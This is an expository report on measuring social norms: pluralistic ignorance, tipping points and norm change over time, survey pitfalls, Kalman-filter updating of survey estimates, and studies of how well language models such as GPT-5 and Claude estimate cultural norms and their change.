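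Drift towards 50 per cent doesn't explain all the evidence alone. Across the 60 countries, 94 per cent of women and 88 per cent of men supported women's freedom to work. Drift should have produced a larger error for women, whose support was further from 50. Instead, people underestimated men's support by 28.6 points and women's by 13.1, which suggests that they held a particular mistaken belief about men. The Saudi students' guesses also depended on the subject. Only 14 per cent of the men disagreed that family life suffers when mothers work full-time, and students who saw no correction guessed about 20 per cent. A strong general drift would have brought that guess much closer to 50.

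However, many of the wrong guesses are probably not firmly held. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes the group as confidently mistaken, but the Saudi men whose guesses were less accurate also tended to be less confident. The increase in sign-ups doesn't show whether the men were firmly mistaken or just unsure, because accurate information helps in both cases. A developer that wants to detect pluralistic ignorance should therefore ask people how sure they are, and include some questions on which the true share is close to half. If guesses are wrong only where nearly everyone agrees, drift toward half is the likelier explanation.

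### Why opinion polls and public writing can miss it

To detect pluralistic ignorance, researchers need to ask members of a group both what they think of a statement and what they believe the rest of the group thinks of it. With only one of these answers, they can't compare actual opinion with perceived opinion. Behaviour is a poor substitute for either answer. In the Saudi national survey, 82 per cent of the men supported women's work outside the home, but only 4 per cent had a wife who worked outside the home. An observer might have inferred from the men's behaviour alone that most of them disapproved.

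Public writing can mislead in a similar way, because the people who speak up are often unusual. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* describes a 1972 study at Vassar College, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. The study's explanation was that a minority of very liberal students and staff were conspicuous. In prisons, guards and inmates with the most hardline views were likely to appoint themselves spokesmen, which made each side seem more hostile to the other than it was.

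It doesn't take many such people to dominate the written record. Suppose 20 per cent of office workers object to undisclosed AI letters and each write ten posts a year saying so, while the other 80 per cent each write one post defending them. For every 100 workers, there are 200 posts against such letters and 80 in favour, so 71 per cent of the posts express the view of a fifth of the people. If some of the 80 per cent also claim to object when they don't, the record is even more lopsided. A language model trained on these posts would reflect what people say in public much better than what they would say in an anonymous survey.

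### What should an assistant do when the two figures differ?

Suppose a reliable survey confirms the figures for the office of 20, where 6 employees want a note about AI help but the average guess is that 15 do. A user asks whether to include a note.

An assistant has reason to follow the perceived norm because the user has to live with the consequences of breaking it, including criticism from colleagues who privately don't mind. Private support may also be weaker than it appears. Of the Saudi men who saw the chart, about two-thirds still took the $5 gift card. Bicchieri's definition of a norm also includes people's expectations, even mistaken ones, and an assistant that quietly ignored those expectations would be using its users to reform the office without asking the users first.

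Advocates of following private opinion can reply that the bereaved colleague will read the letter alone and probably doesn't want a note about software in it. Including the note would satisfy a wish that most of the staff don't hold but attribute to one another. It would also give the reader one more reason to think that the office expects such notes. Following a mistaken belief can leave people much worse off. In the Saudi recruitment experiment, some women who did not learn of men's support passed up work that paid 20 per cent more, and would probably have taken it if they had known. This argument is strongest when an act is private and the survey covered the people it affects, and weaker when other people will see the act and can punish it.

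An assistant could also report both figures, telling the user that about three in ten of their colleagues want a note but most people there think the others do. The user can then decide which figure matters more, since they know things the assistant doesn't, such as how close the colleague is and whether the letter will be passed around. This is also the option with experimental support. The Saudi researchers gave people accurate figures and left the choice to them, and some chose differently as a result, though many did not.

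Reporting both also has risks. If polite answers have distorted the private figure, a user who relies on it may break a rule that people do care about. As with the Saudi students, a correction can have side effects, and an assistant that repeats such figures to many users may change the norm itself, which a later section examines. These risks are reasons to state how and when the figures were collected, and to mention a gap only if it is too large for drift to explain. But withholding the private figure would leave the user with a belief that the assistant has good reason to think is false.

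An assistant that acts without supervision can't always leave the choice to the user. If it has to send the letter itself, it should ask beforehand whether to include the note. When it can't ask, it could follow private opinion for a message that only the recipient will see, and the perceived norm for something the whole office will read. But it should not follow perceived norms that harm people, such as the discriminatory hiring norms described earlier.

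## Measuring a norm while it moves

Suppose the survey of the office of 20 took place two years ago, when 6 employees wanted a note about AI help and the average guess was 15. Before quoting those figures, an assistant has to judge whether they still hold. That depends on how quickly and in what way the norm is changing, which can't be determined from a single survey.

### How norms change

A norm can change because people gradually change their minds, or because older people with one view die and younger people with another take their place, even if hardly anyone changes their mind. It can also last for years and then collapse within months once enough people have dropped it, which researchers call tipping. Changes can reverse, as when people welcome a new technology and later turn against it.

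The replacement of generations is slow. Take the hypothetical country in which 90 per cent of older adults and 30 per cent of younger ones favour disclosing AI help. Suppose that 2 per cent of the adult population dies each year, all from the older group, and that as many young people come of age with the views of the younger group. National support then falls by

0.02 × (90 − 30) = 1.2 points a year.

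At that rate, a 10-point fall takes more than eight years. If support falls 10 points in a single year, either people have changed their minds or something about the survey has changed.

Researchers can distinguish generational replacement from people changing their minds by comparing the answers of people born in the same years across successive surveys. If 90 per cent of those born before 1980 favour disclosure in both 2026 and 2036 while the national figure falls, replacement is the likely cause. If support within that group drops to 70 per cent, many of them have changed their minds. This comparison shows only the net change, however. If a tenth of the group switches in each direction, the figure stays the same, and only a panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, would show that they had switched.

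A reversal takes at least three surveys to detect. Two surveys ten years apart could show no change in a norm that had loosened for five years and tightened for the next five.

### An experiment that produced tipping

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) deliberately caused conventions to tip. They randomly assigned 194 people recruited online to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on one name.

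The researchers then added confederates, who kept using a new name whatever anyone else did. Each of the five trials compared a group in which confederates made up less than 25 per cent with one in which they made up 25 to 31 per cent. In one trial, the two groups differed by a single confederate. In the groups with fewer confederates, an average of 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the final round. In the groups with more, between 72 and 100 per cent switched where confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of the group, and everyone switched where they made up 31 per cent.

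Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in recent rounds. A memory of about 12 rounds fitted the participants' choices well. With that memory, a person switches when at least 7 of their last 12 partners have used the new name. The chance of meeting that many users is about 0.4 per cent if 20 per cent of the group uses the new name, 1.4 per cent if 25 per cent does, and 16 per cent if 40 per cent does. Each person who switches therefore makes others more likely to switch. Below the threshold, too few people switch to start this process, and those who do soon switch back because most of their partners still use the old name.

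The 25 per cent threshold won't apply everywhere, as Centola and colleagues stress. Earlier models and case studies suggested thresholds from 10 to 40 per cent. A name for a face is a pure convention that nobody has moral feelings about, and people may give up a real norm less easily. The participants could also see what their partners chose, whereas a colleague who receives an undisclosed AI letter can't tell that the sender has departed from custom.

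### Signs that a norm may be about to tip

An ordinary opinion poll can miss that a norm is near a tipping point. Suppose an office has 100 employees who all add a note about AI help. Ten of them are about to stop, whatever the others do. Another ten will stop once 10 people have, another ten once 20 have, and so on. Soon nobody adds the note. In a second office, identical except that the second ten employees will wait until 15 people have stopped, only the first ten stop.

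To tell the offices apart, a researcher would have to ask employees how many colleagues would need to drop the note before they did too. People can't answer such questions precisely, so the researcher could learn that a sudden change is possible but not when it will come.

Three other signals could indicate that a norm may collapse. Private support for the norm may fall while people still guess that support is high, which the two-step method can reveal. The share of people who would break the norm regardless of others may grow. People may also become less sure what others expect. These signals follow from Bicchieri's account of norms, but that doesn't show how well they would predict a real collapse.

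### Everyday norms over twenty years

Most everyday norms seem to change slowly. The best evidence is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, reported in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In 2023 and 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in ten situations, including a funeral, a bus and a job interview. The six-point scale ran from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. Gelfand and colleagues had collected ratings of twelve of these behaviours in the same situations between 2000 and 2003, so the study could compare the two periods in 22 societies.

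| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Reading a newspaper | +0.20 | 91% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Kissing | −0.07 | 36% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The other three behaviours, talking, singing and bargaining, changed by 0.02 points or less. The average change across all twelve behaviours is only +0.06, a very small trend towards permissiveness. An assistant that knew only about this trend would give bad advice on flirting. The researchers had expected vulgar behaviours to become more acceptable as people cared less about purity, but they became less acceptable. The researchers suggest that people may have become more concerned about offending others.

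These figures are averages over ten situations and 22 societies, so a small average change can include larger changes in particular situations or societies. Kissing became more acceptable in over a third of the societies and less acceptable in most of the rest.

With only two dates, the comparison also can't show when the changes happened. The acceptability rating for headphones may have risen steadily by 0.024 points a year (0.48 / 20), or by almost half a point within a year or two. It may even have risen by 0.8 and then fallen back. An assistant would need to give different advice about the future in each case.

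### When the survey changes instead of the norm

A change in who answers can look like a change in the norm. Suppose students in some country rate headphones on a bus 5 and everyone else rates them 4. If students make up 30 per cent of the first sample and 80 per cent of the second, the average rises from 4.3 to 4.8 without anyone changing their mind. This rise is about as large as the change for headphones in the table.

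The Global Study is open to this problem because it used convenience samples. More than half of the participants were students, and the analysis of change controlled only for age and gender. The pattern of change was very similar across the 22 societies, which would be unlikely if local accidents of recruitment had caused it, but a change in recruitment across most of the societies could have produced it. Careless answers can also affect the measured change. For behaviours that people find inconsiderate only in certain situations, the analysis first showed a slight move towards permissiveness, but the direction reversed when the researchers excluded participants who had failed an attention check.

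A change in the question can have the same effect. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) reports that 13 per cent of American teenagers said in 2023 that they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and 26 per cent in 2024. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at 54 per cent in autumn 2025, but its question covered chatbots in general. A student who used only Microsoft's Copilot would count in the last survey but not in the first two.

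Researchers can measure the effect of new wording by giving a random half of the sample the old question. Suppose the old question had produced 40 per cent in 2025 and the new one 54 per cent. Then 14 points of the 28-point rise since 2024 would be due to the wording.

This remedy doesn't help when the words stay the same but their meaning changes. According to Pew Research Center (2025), the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26 per cent in December 2022 to 47 per cent in June 2025. People asked about AI today may have something quite different in mind than respondents did in 2022. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this problem in a Swiss survey by giving everyone the same definition, with examples such as Siri and self-driving cars. But many people in the second wave had probably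 heard of ChatGPT and may have thought of it anyway.

### Why the most common answer misleads

Even with a fixed question and a good sample, a researcher can miss a change by recording only the most common answer. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, mainly for testing language models. Each pair gives the answers to one question in one country at two dates between 1985 and 2022. Most of the questions concern personal attitudes, not norms in Bicchieri's sense, but recording only the most common answer can hide a change in either.

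For one question, people in Bangladesh said whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country. The last column below is the difference between the two years' running totals, added from the top row down.

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Gap in running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 0 |

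"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, although the share of people who considered army rule good rose from 7 to 39 per cent. To measure such changes, Saha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is how far people's answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. With four options, it is the sum of the gaps divided by three, which here is about 0.25 of the length of the scale. They count 0.20 or more as a very strong shift.

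The most common answer can also change when opinion has barely moved. Americans were asked in 1987 and 1992 how much conflict there was between the unemployed and people with jobs. The most common answer went from "not very strong" to "strong", but the distance between the two years' answers was only 0.024. Saha and colleagues treat opinion as stable if the distance is at most 0.03. This allowance is sensible because two random samples of 500 people from an unchanged population would typically differ by about 0.02.

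Both errors are common. The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 per cent of the pairs in which opinion had shifted, and it changed in 8.5 per cent of the stable pairs. An assistant should therefore store the whole response distribution for each date. It should also record the direction of any change, because the distance between two distributions is the same whether people have become stricter or more lenient.

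### Combining old and new surveys

When a new survey arrives, the old one usually still contains some information. A standard method called a Kalman filter combines the two according to their reliability. It works for an average rating or for the share of people who choose an answer, and its simplest version assumes that the norm takes a random step up or down each year:

norm this year = norm last year + step

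survey result = norm this year + error

Let P be the variance of the old estimate, which is the square of its standard error. Q is the variance of the yearly step, and R is the variance of the new survey's error. A year after the old survey, its variance as an estimate of the current norm has grown to P + Q, because the norm has moved by an unknown amount. The new survey gets the weight

weight = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

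and the new estimate is

old estimate + weight × (survey result − old estimate).

Its variance is weight × R.

The Global Study has an average of 54 ratings for each behaviour in each situation and society. Assuming individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error is 1.4 / √54 = 0.19, and squaring it gives 0.036 for both P and R. The change of +0.48 for headphones gives a rough estimate of the yearly step. Random steps partly cancel out, so the typical change over twenty years is only √20 times the typical yearly step. That makes the yearly step roughly 0.48 / √20 = 0.11, and squaring it gives a Q of about 0.012.

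Suppose the average rating for headphones on a bus in one society was 4.0 in the old survey and is 4.3 in a new one a year later. The weight is 0.048 / 0.084 = 0.57, and the new estimate is 4.0 + 0.57 × 0.3 = 4.17. The table compares this with an invented norm about undisclosed AI letters that typically moves half a point a year.

| | Headphones on a bus | Undisclosed AI letters |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yearly step | 0.11 | 0.50 |
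| Weight on the new survey | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| New estimate | 4.17 | 4.27 |
| Typical error without the new survey | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Typical error with it | 0.14 | 0.18 |

For the AI letters, the new survey removes about two-thirds of the error. For headphones, the improvement is smaller, and more than half of it comes from having more ratings. If the researchers had collected all 108 ratings in the first year, the error a year later would have been down to 0.17.

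Yearly surveys would reveal even less about the direction of a slow change. If headphones gained a steady 0.024 points a year, each year's change would be about an eighth of the standard error of 0.19. The difference between two surveys has a standard error of √2 × 0.19 = 0.27, so the change would take about 22 years to exceed two standard errors. Averaging over all ten situations would shorten this to about seven years at best. For norms like this, a developer would learn more by spending the money on situations and groups that nobody has surveyed.

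The method works badly when a norm suddenly collapses. Suppose the rating for headphones fell by 2 points in a year. With a weight of 0.57 on the new survey, the estimate would fall by only 1.1 points, leaving it 0.9 too high, while the formula would still give a typical error of 0.14. A researcher could easily spot the problem, because under the model's assumptions the new survey should typically differ from the old estimate by √0.084 = 0.29 points, and a difference of 2 is about seven times that. The researcher should then check the sample and the wording, give the old estimate much less weight and repeat the survey soon.

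The formula also assumes that errors are random. If every survey includes too many students, combining surveys won't remove the error, and the calculated precision will be misleading.

### How soon to ask again

The same model suggests how long to wait between surveys. If E is the largest typical error that a developer is willing to accept, the estimate lasts for

(E² − P) / Q years.

With E at 0.3 points, the headphones estimate lasts (0.09 − 0.036) / 0.012 = 4.5 years, and the estimate for AI letters lasts less than three months. Collecting 400 ratings instead of 54 would extend these periods to about seven years for headphones and four months for AI letters. A larger sample therefore adds little time when the norm is changing quickly.

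Repeating a survey too soon can also waste money. In January 2026, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 American adults what AI tools should be allowed to do, and in April YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) covered many of the same uses. Opposition to personalised legal advice fell from 49 to 45 per cent. The margin of error in January was 3.9 points. If April's was similar, the difference between the two polls has a margin of about 5.5 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Opposition to instructions for making weapons fell from 81 to 76 per cent. Margins are narrower for percentages far from 50, so this fall is at the edge of what chance would produce, but one borderline result among ten such comparisons is not surprising.

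### Norms about using AI

Use of AI and opinion of it have both changed quickly, though not always in the same direction. The share of Americans who use AI daily in their personal lives rose from 15 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, according to NORC (2026). But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' views of AI have soured as their use of it has increased. In Switzerland, Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and a similar number 17 months later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who found the use of AI in decisions "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 per cent. An assistant that inferred approval from growing use would have been wrong about how opinion was changing.

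Opinions about different uses of AI can also move in opposite directions. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) compares three yearly surveys in which British undergraduates said which uses of AI they considered acceptable in assessed work. The share who accepted including AI-generated text directly rose from 3 to 6 to 15 per cent, while the share who accepted asking AI to explain concepts fell from 66 to 63 to 58 per cent. Some of this may be due to changes in the survey. A different company ran the first wave, and Stephenson and Armstrong advise caution because the list of answers grew each year.

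The share who accepted AI-generated text rose by 3 points and then by 9, which gives a rough idea of how quickly such a norm can move. The average squared change is (9 + 81) / 2 = 45, and sampling error accounts for only about 1 of that if each survey had around 1,000 respondents. The typical yearly step is therefore about √44 = 6.6 points. With a step that large, the newest survey gets a weight of 0.97, so last year's figure adds almost nothing to the estimate. Two changes are too few to estimate the step reliably, but even a step of 3 points would give the newest survey a weight of about 0.9.

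In the same surveys, acceptance exceeded use by an average of 16 points in the first year, 6 in the second and 4 in the third. Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that students had formed views about AI tools before they began using them. If so, students' private opinions were some indication of what they would later do.

Norms about disclosing AI use may not be changing as fast. For *From Novelty to Normalisation*, Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at Ulster University every February from 2024 to 2026. Students reported more experience with AI over time and increasingly believed that other students used it for coursework. But their wish to be told when an instructor used AI-created teaching material stayed high, with no significant change. People may get used to AI without caring less about disclosure, so an assistant shouldn't assume that a disclosure norm is weakening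 just because AI tools have become common.

Most other figures on disclosure come from a single date. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 72 per cent of Americans thought patients should be told if AI takes notes during a medical appointment, and 56 per cent thought they should be told if AI schedules one. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults by the AI company Use.AI. In that poll, 46 per cent said they would not disclose AI's role in their own work, but 54 per cent said others should. Among scientists, the gap between formal rules and practice is even wider. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) cites a finding by He and Bu that about 70 per cent of the journals they analysed had AI policies, but only about 0.1 per cent of papers since 2023 contained an explicit disclosure.

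Some surveys also measure something slightly different from a norm. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) asked PhD researchers how comfortable they were with various uses of AI, and acknowledges that comfort may reflect familiarity with the tools as well as views about what is legitimate. McClain and colleagues found that 59 per cent of American teenagers thought students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. This is an empirical expectation, and it doesn't show whether the teenagers think their classmates disapprove.

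For the condolence letter, a developer would need repeated measurements of what office workers privately want and what they think their colleagues expect. The surveys above don't provide them, so the size of the yearly step is still a guess. A developer could start with two surveys six months apart, using the same questions and recruitment method. The next survey could come a year later if the results differed by no more than sampling error, but should follow within a few months if they differed by much more.

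## How accurately language models estimate norms and their change

No developer could afford to survey every group about every situation, let alone every year. A cheaper option is to ask a language model how people would answer. Researchers can compare these estimates with real surveys to measure two kinds of accuracy. Snapshot accuracy is how close an estimate comes to the norm measured at one date. Change accuracy is how well estimates for several dates reproduce the direction, size and timing of a measured change. A model that gave the correct 2018 figure whatever year the prompt named would have excellent snapshot accuracy for 2018 but would not reproduce any change.

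### Predicting American ratings

In May 2025, Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, to estimate the average rating, from 0 to 9, that Americans would give each of the 555 everyday scenarios in the American survey described earlier. The estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the survey's averages and missed them by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 participants gave ratings that were, on average, further from the survey's averages. Participants could choose only whole numbers, but when the researchers rounded the model's estimates to whole numbers too, the estimates were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants.

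However, the model was predicting the average while the participants were giving their own ratings. Suppose a participant knows that the average rating for reading in church is about 6 but sees nothing wrong with it and answers 9. The comparison counts the 3-point difference as an error. As calculated earlier, individual ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about 2 points. If they follow a bell curve, participants' ratings will differ from the average by a mean of about 1.6 points, even if everyone knows what the average is.

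Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people's ratings reflect a shared standard. They also suggest that future studies give people and models the same task. Until someone does, the result shows that GPT-4.5 was a better guide to American opinion than one American's own rating, but not that it was better than people at predicting what others think.

The researchers repeated the test in August 2025 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose average errors were between 0.76 and 0.87 points. GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91 per cent) but had a larger average error (0.81 points). This can happen because explained variance is unaffected by an error that is the same in every estimate. For example, a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would still explain 100 per cent of the variance.

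Some individual errors were large. Participants gave mumbling at the movies an average of 4.0, perhaps because it disturbs people less than talking, but all four models put it below 2. Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class almost 6 points too low. The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so asking a second model is a weak check on the first. If four models had equally large and unrelated errors, averaging their estimates would halve the typical error. With the average correlation in this test, about 0.49, the error would shrink only to

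√((1 + 3 × 0.49) / 4) = 0.79

of its original size.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A model can estimate American norms well without knowing how they differ from norms elsewhere. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that each of 90 societies gave to each of the 150 scenarios in the Global Study of Everyday Norms.

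Within a society, the estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the model. But much of this agreement reflects norms that societies share. If people nearly everywhere think it is worse to laugh at a funeral than at a party, a model could score well by giving all 90 societies the same 150 ratings.

Eriksson and colleagues therefore compared the estimates with the survey across societies for each scenario separately. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. Sampling error in the survey can't explain this, because even perfect estimates would have reached about 0.90. The models also greatly underestimated the differences between societies (compression). The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was 43 to 49 per cent of the survey's, or 47 to 54 per cent after a correction for sampling error.

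The two problems add up. When people in a society rated a scenario one point above or below the average for all societies, the models' estimates moved in the same direction by an average of 0.17 to 0.44 points, depending on the model and the region. A user who asks how manners in another country differ from those at home will therefore hear about only part of the difference, and sometimes about a difference that doesn't exist.

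GPT-5 was tested in both the American study and this one. Its average error was 9 per cent of the length of the scale for the American ratings and 17 per cent across the 90 societies. It came closer to the average rating than 99 per cent of the American participants did, but in the average society of the Global Study it came closer than only 55 per cent of respondents. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different scenarios. All four models also tended to be too strict, rating behaviours 0.19 to 0.64 points lower than people did on the Global Study's scale, which is 5 points long.

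Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey across societies at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviours that respondents considered vulgar, possibly because people write more about how such norms differ between cultures. Whether respondents considered a behaviour inconsiderate made little difference to accuracy. Someone who objects to a letter that AI wrote without disclosure would probably call it inconsiderate rather than vulgar, so the models' success with kissing is no reason to trust their estimates of disclosure norms.

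### Local languages and unnamed countries

The main prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in local languages. Eriksson and colleagues also tried prompts in the language of the survey for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. This raised the correlations across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and recovered 22 to 69 per cent of the missing variation, depending on the model.

However, some of the variation that returned did not match the measured differences between countries. When the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, using each country's own language made the differences between countries more accurate in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a particularly good test because respondents in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between these two countries,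 in English or in Arabic.

Many users won't name a country. When no country was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But depending on the model, survey answers from 3 to 23 other societies matched these ratings better than Americans' answers did. A user in Nairobi who doesn't mention Kenya may therefore get a model's somewhat inaccurate estimate of American norms.

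Most participants in the Global Study were students, so the models may have been describing a different population. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about university students. Its correlation with the students' ratings was 0.30, barely higher than the 0.28 with the general prompt. Nationally representative samples would still provide a stronger test.

### A map of national values

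Models do better on broad values. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four models (Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) against the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust since 1981. The study covered 40 countries with at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023. Most of the questions are about personal attitudes, so it tests knowledge of what people privately think more than knowledge of norms in Bicchieri's sense.

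Daryani and colleagues gave each country a position on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and combines eight measures, including the importance of God and national pride. The other runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression, and combines five measures, including trust in other people and acceptance of homosexuality. To combine answers on different scales, the researchers subtract the average for all respondents from a country's average and divide by the standard deviation. The importance of God, for example, has an overall average of 7.67 out of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.06. A country with an average of 6.14 is less religious, so it scores

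−(6.14 − 7.67) / 3.06 = 0.5

towards the secular end. The country's position on the axis is the average of its scores on all eight measures.

The researchers then asked each model what share of adults in the country would choose each answer. They repeated every question ten times, averaged the shares and calculated the model's position for the country in the same way. The average distance from the most recent survey's position was 0.15 for Gemini, 0.18 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT and 0.24 for Qwen. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. When the prompt named no country, the models' distances were 0.49 to 0.62. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

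The estimates were also much less compressed than in the Global Study. Across four models and two axes, their spread was clearly too narrow in only three of the eight combinations. Compression was strongest for Claude on the axis from traditional to secular values, where the estimates had 65 per cent of the real spread.

### Why the two studies disagree about compression

Averaging many questions could produce much of this difference by itself. Suppose countries differ in a general tendency that affects every question, with a standard deviation of 1, and in peculiarities of each question, with a standard deviation of 2. A model that has learned only the general tendency will produce estimates with a standard deviation of 1. On a single question, the real values have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.24, so the model's estimates vary 1 / 2.24 = 45 per cent as much as the real values.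 In an average of eight questions, the peculiarities partly cancel out, so the real standard deviation falls to √(1 + 4/8) = 1.22 and the same model's estimates vary 82 per cent as much as the real values.

Eriksson and colleagues scored each scenario separately, whereas Daryani and colleagues scored averages of five or eight measures. The topics also differed. The map relies heavily on religion, abortion and homosexuality, which societies debate publicly, while few people publish their views on talking in a restaurant. The models may also have learned some of the World Values Survey's published results.

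The studies also used different models, countries and kinds of sample, so they can't separate these explanations. Scoring the map's thirteen measures one at a time could test the effect of averaging. For an assistant, accuracy on single questions matters more than accuracy on the map, because a user who wants to know about one act in one situation gains little from a model that places their country correctly between traditional and secular.

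### How far behind the estimates are

Daryani and colleagues looked at prompts that named a country but no year to find out which period a model describes by default. For each of the 36 countries whose values had changed noticeably, they found the survey closest to the model's answer. The lag is the number of years between that survey and the country's most recent one. The last row of the table is calculated from the survey dates.

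| | Average lag | Latest survey is the closest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% of countries |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% |
| One survey picked at random | about 8 years | 30% |

The last row suggests that Claude's seven-year lag may come from random error rather than from describing societies as they were seven years earlier. The lag can't be negative, because no survey is later than the latest one, so every random error in a model's answer either leaves the lag at zero or increases it. For a country with surveys in 2006, 2012 and 2018, picking one at random gives an average lag of (0 + 6 + 12) / 3 = 6 years. Many countries had four surveys or longer gaps between them, which raises the average to about eight. The 95 per cent interval for Claude's lag, 4.9 to 9.3 years, includes that figure.

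Claude's answers were almost as close to the second most recent survey (an average distance of 0.184) as to the latest (0.180), but much further from the oldest surveys (0.295). The other models' answers also fitted old surveys worse than recent ones. The answers therefore reflect the recent past, but too imprecisely to be dated to within a few years. The lag is also measured from each country's last survey, which took place between 2017 and 2023, so it is not yet known how far the answers are from opinion in 2026.

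Saha and colleagues, who compiled the ChronoCulture pairs of survey results, found a similar pattern with six other models and single questions. When the prompt gave no year, a model's answer was closest to the latest survey in 46 to 48 per cent of cases. They also compared one of the models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, with chance. Where only two surveys were available, its answer was closer to the later one 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

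### Direction, distance and timing

When Daryani and colleagues named the year of each survey in the prompt, the models moved 83 to 92 per cent of the 36 countries in roughly the right direction (within 90 degrees of the real movement on the map) between the first survey and the last. But nearly all the countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could get this result by moving every country in that direction.

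The models also underestimated the change in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction. Claude's estimates changed 45 per cent as much as the survey results, Gemini's 56 per cent, GPT's 58 per cent and Qwen's 68 per cent. In four other countries, where the survey results had barely changed, every model's estimates changed more than the results had.

To test whether the models had the timing right, the researchers shuffled each model's steps between surveys. Suppose a country became more secular between 2006 and 2012 and then moved towards self-expression between 2012 and 2018, so that its two steps on the map are at right angles. For each period, the researchers take the cosine of the angle between the model's step and the real one. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A model that gets both steps right has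 an average cosine of 1, but if its steps are swapped, the average falls to 0. The timing signal is the result in the correct order minus the average over all orders, or

1 − (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

A second model might estimate that the country moved diagonally in both periods. Its overall direction would be right, but its average cosine would be 0.71 in either order, so its timing signal would be 0.

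Across the 36 countries, the signal was 0.12 for Gemini, 0.09 for Claude, 0.05 for GPT and 0.00 for Qwen. Only Gemini's and Claude's signals were distinguishable from zero, and Claude's only barely. The test is weak when a country has just two steps to swap. In the 14 countries with four surveys, the signals rose to 0.20, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.03, and GPT's was then distinguishable from zero too. When the researchers instead left out nine countries with incomplete data, only Gemini's signal was distinguishable from zero. At least one model therefore contains a little information about when countries changed.

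Six countries reversed course during the period: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, there were 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. In seven of them, the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey. This is no better than chance, since steps in random directions would turn that sharply a third of the time, or in eight cases. Daryani and colleagues also required the model to travel at least half the real distance around the turn, which left four cases: Japan for both Claude and GPT, Indonesia for GPT, and Jordan for Gemini. In Zimbabwe, Claude turned at the right time but covered only 19 per cent of the distance.

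### Two dates for the same question

The ChronoCulture pairs show changes in answers to individual questions that a country's position on the map can hide. Saha and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models to predict the full response distribution for both the older and the newer year of each pair.

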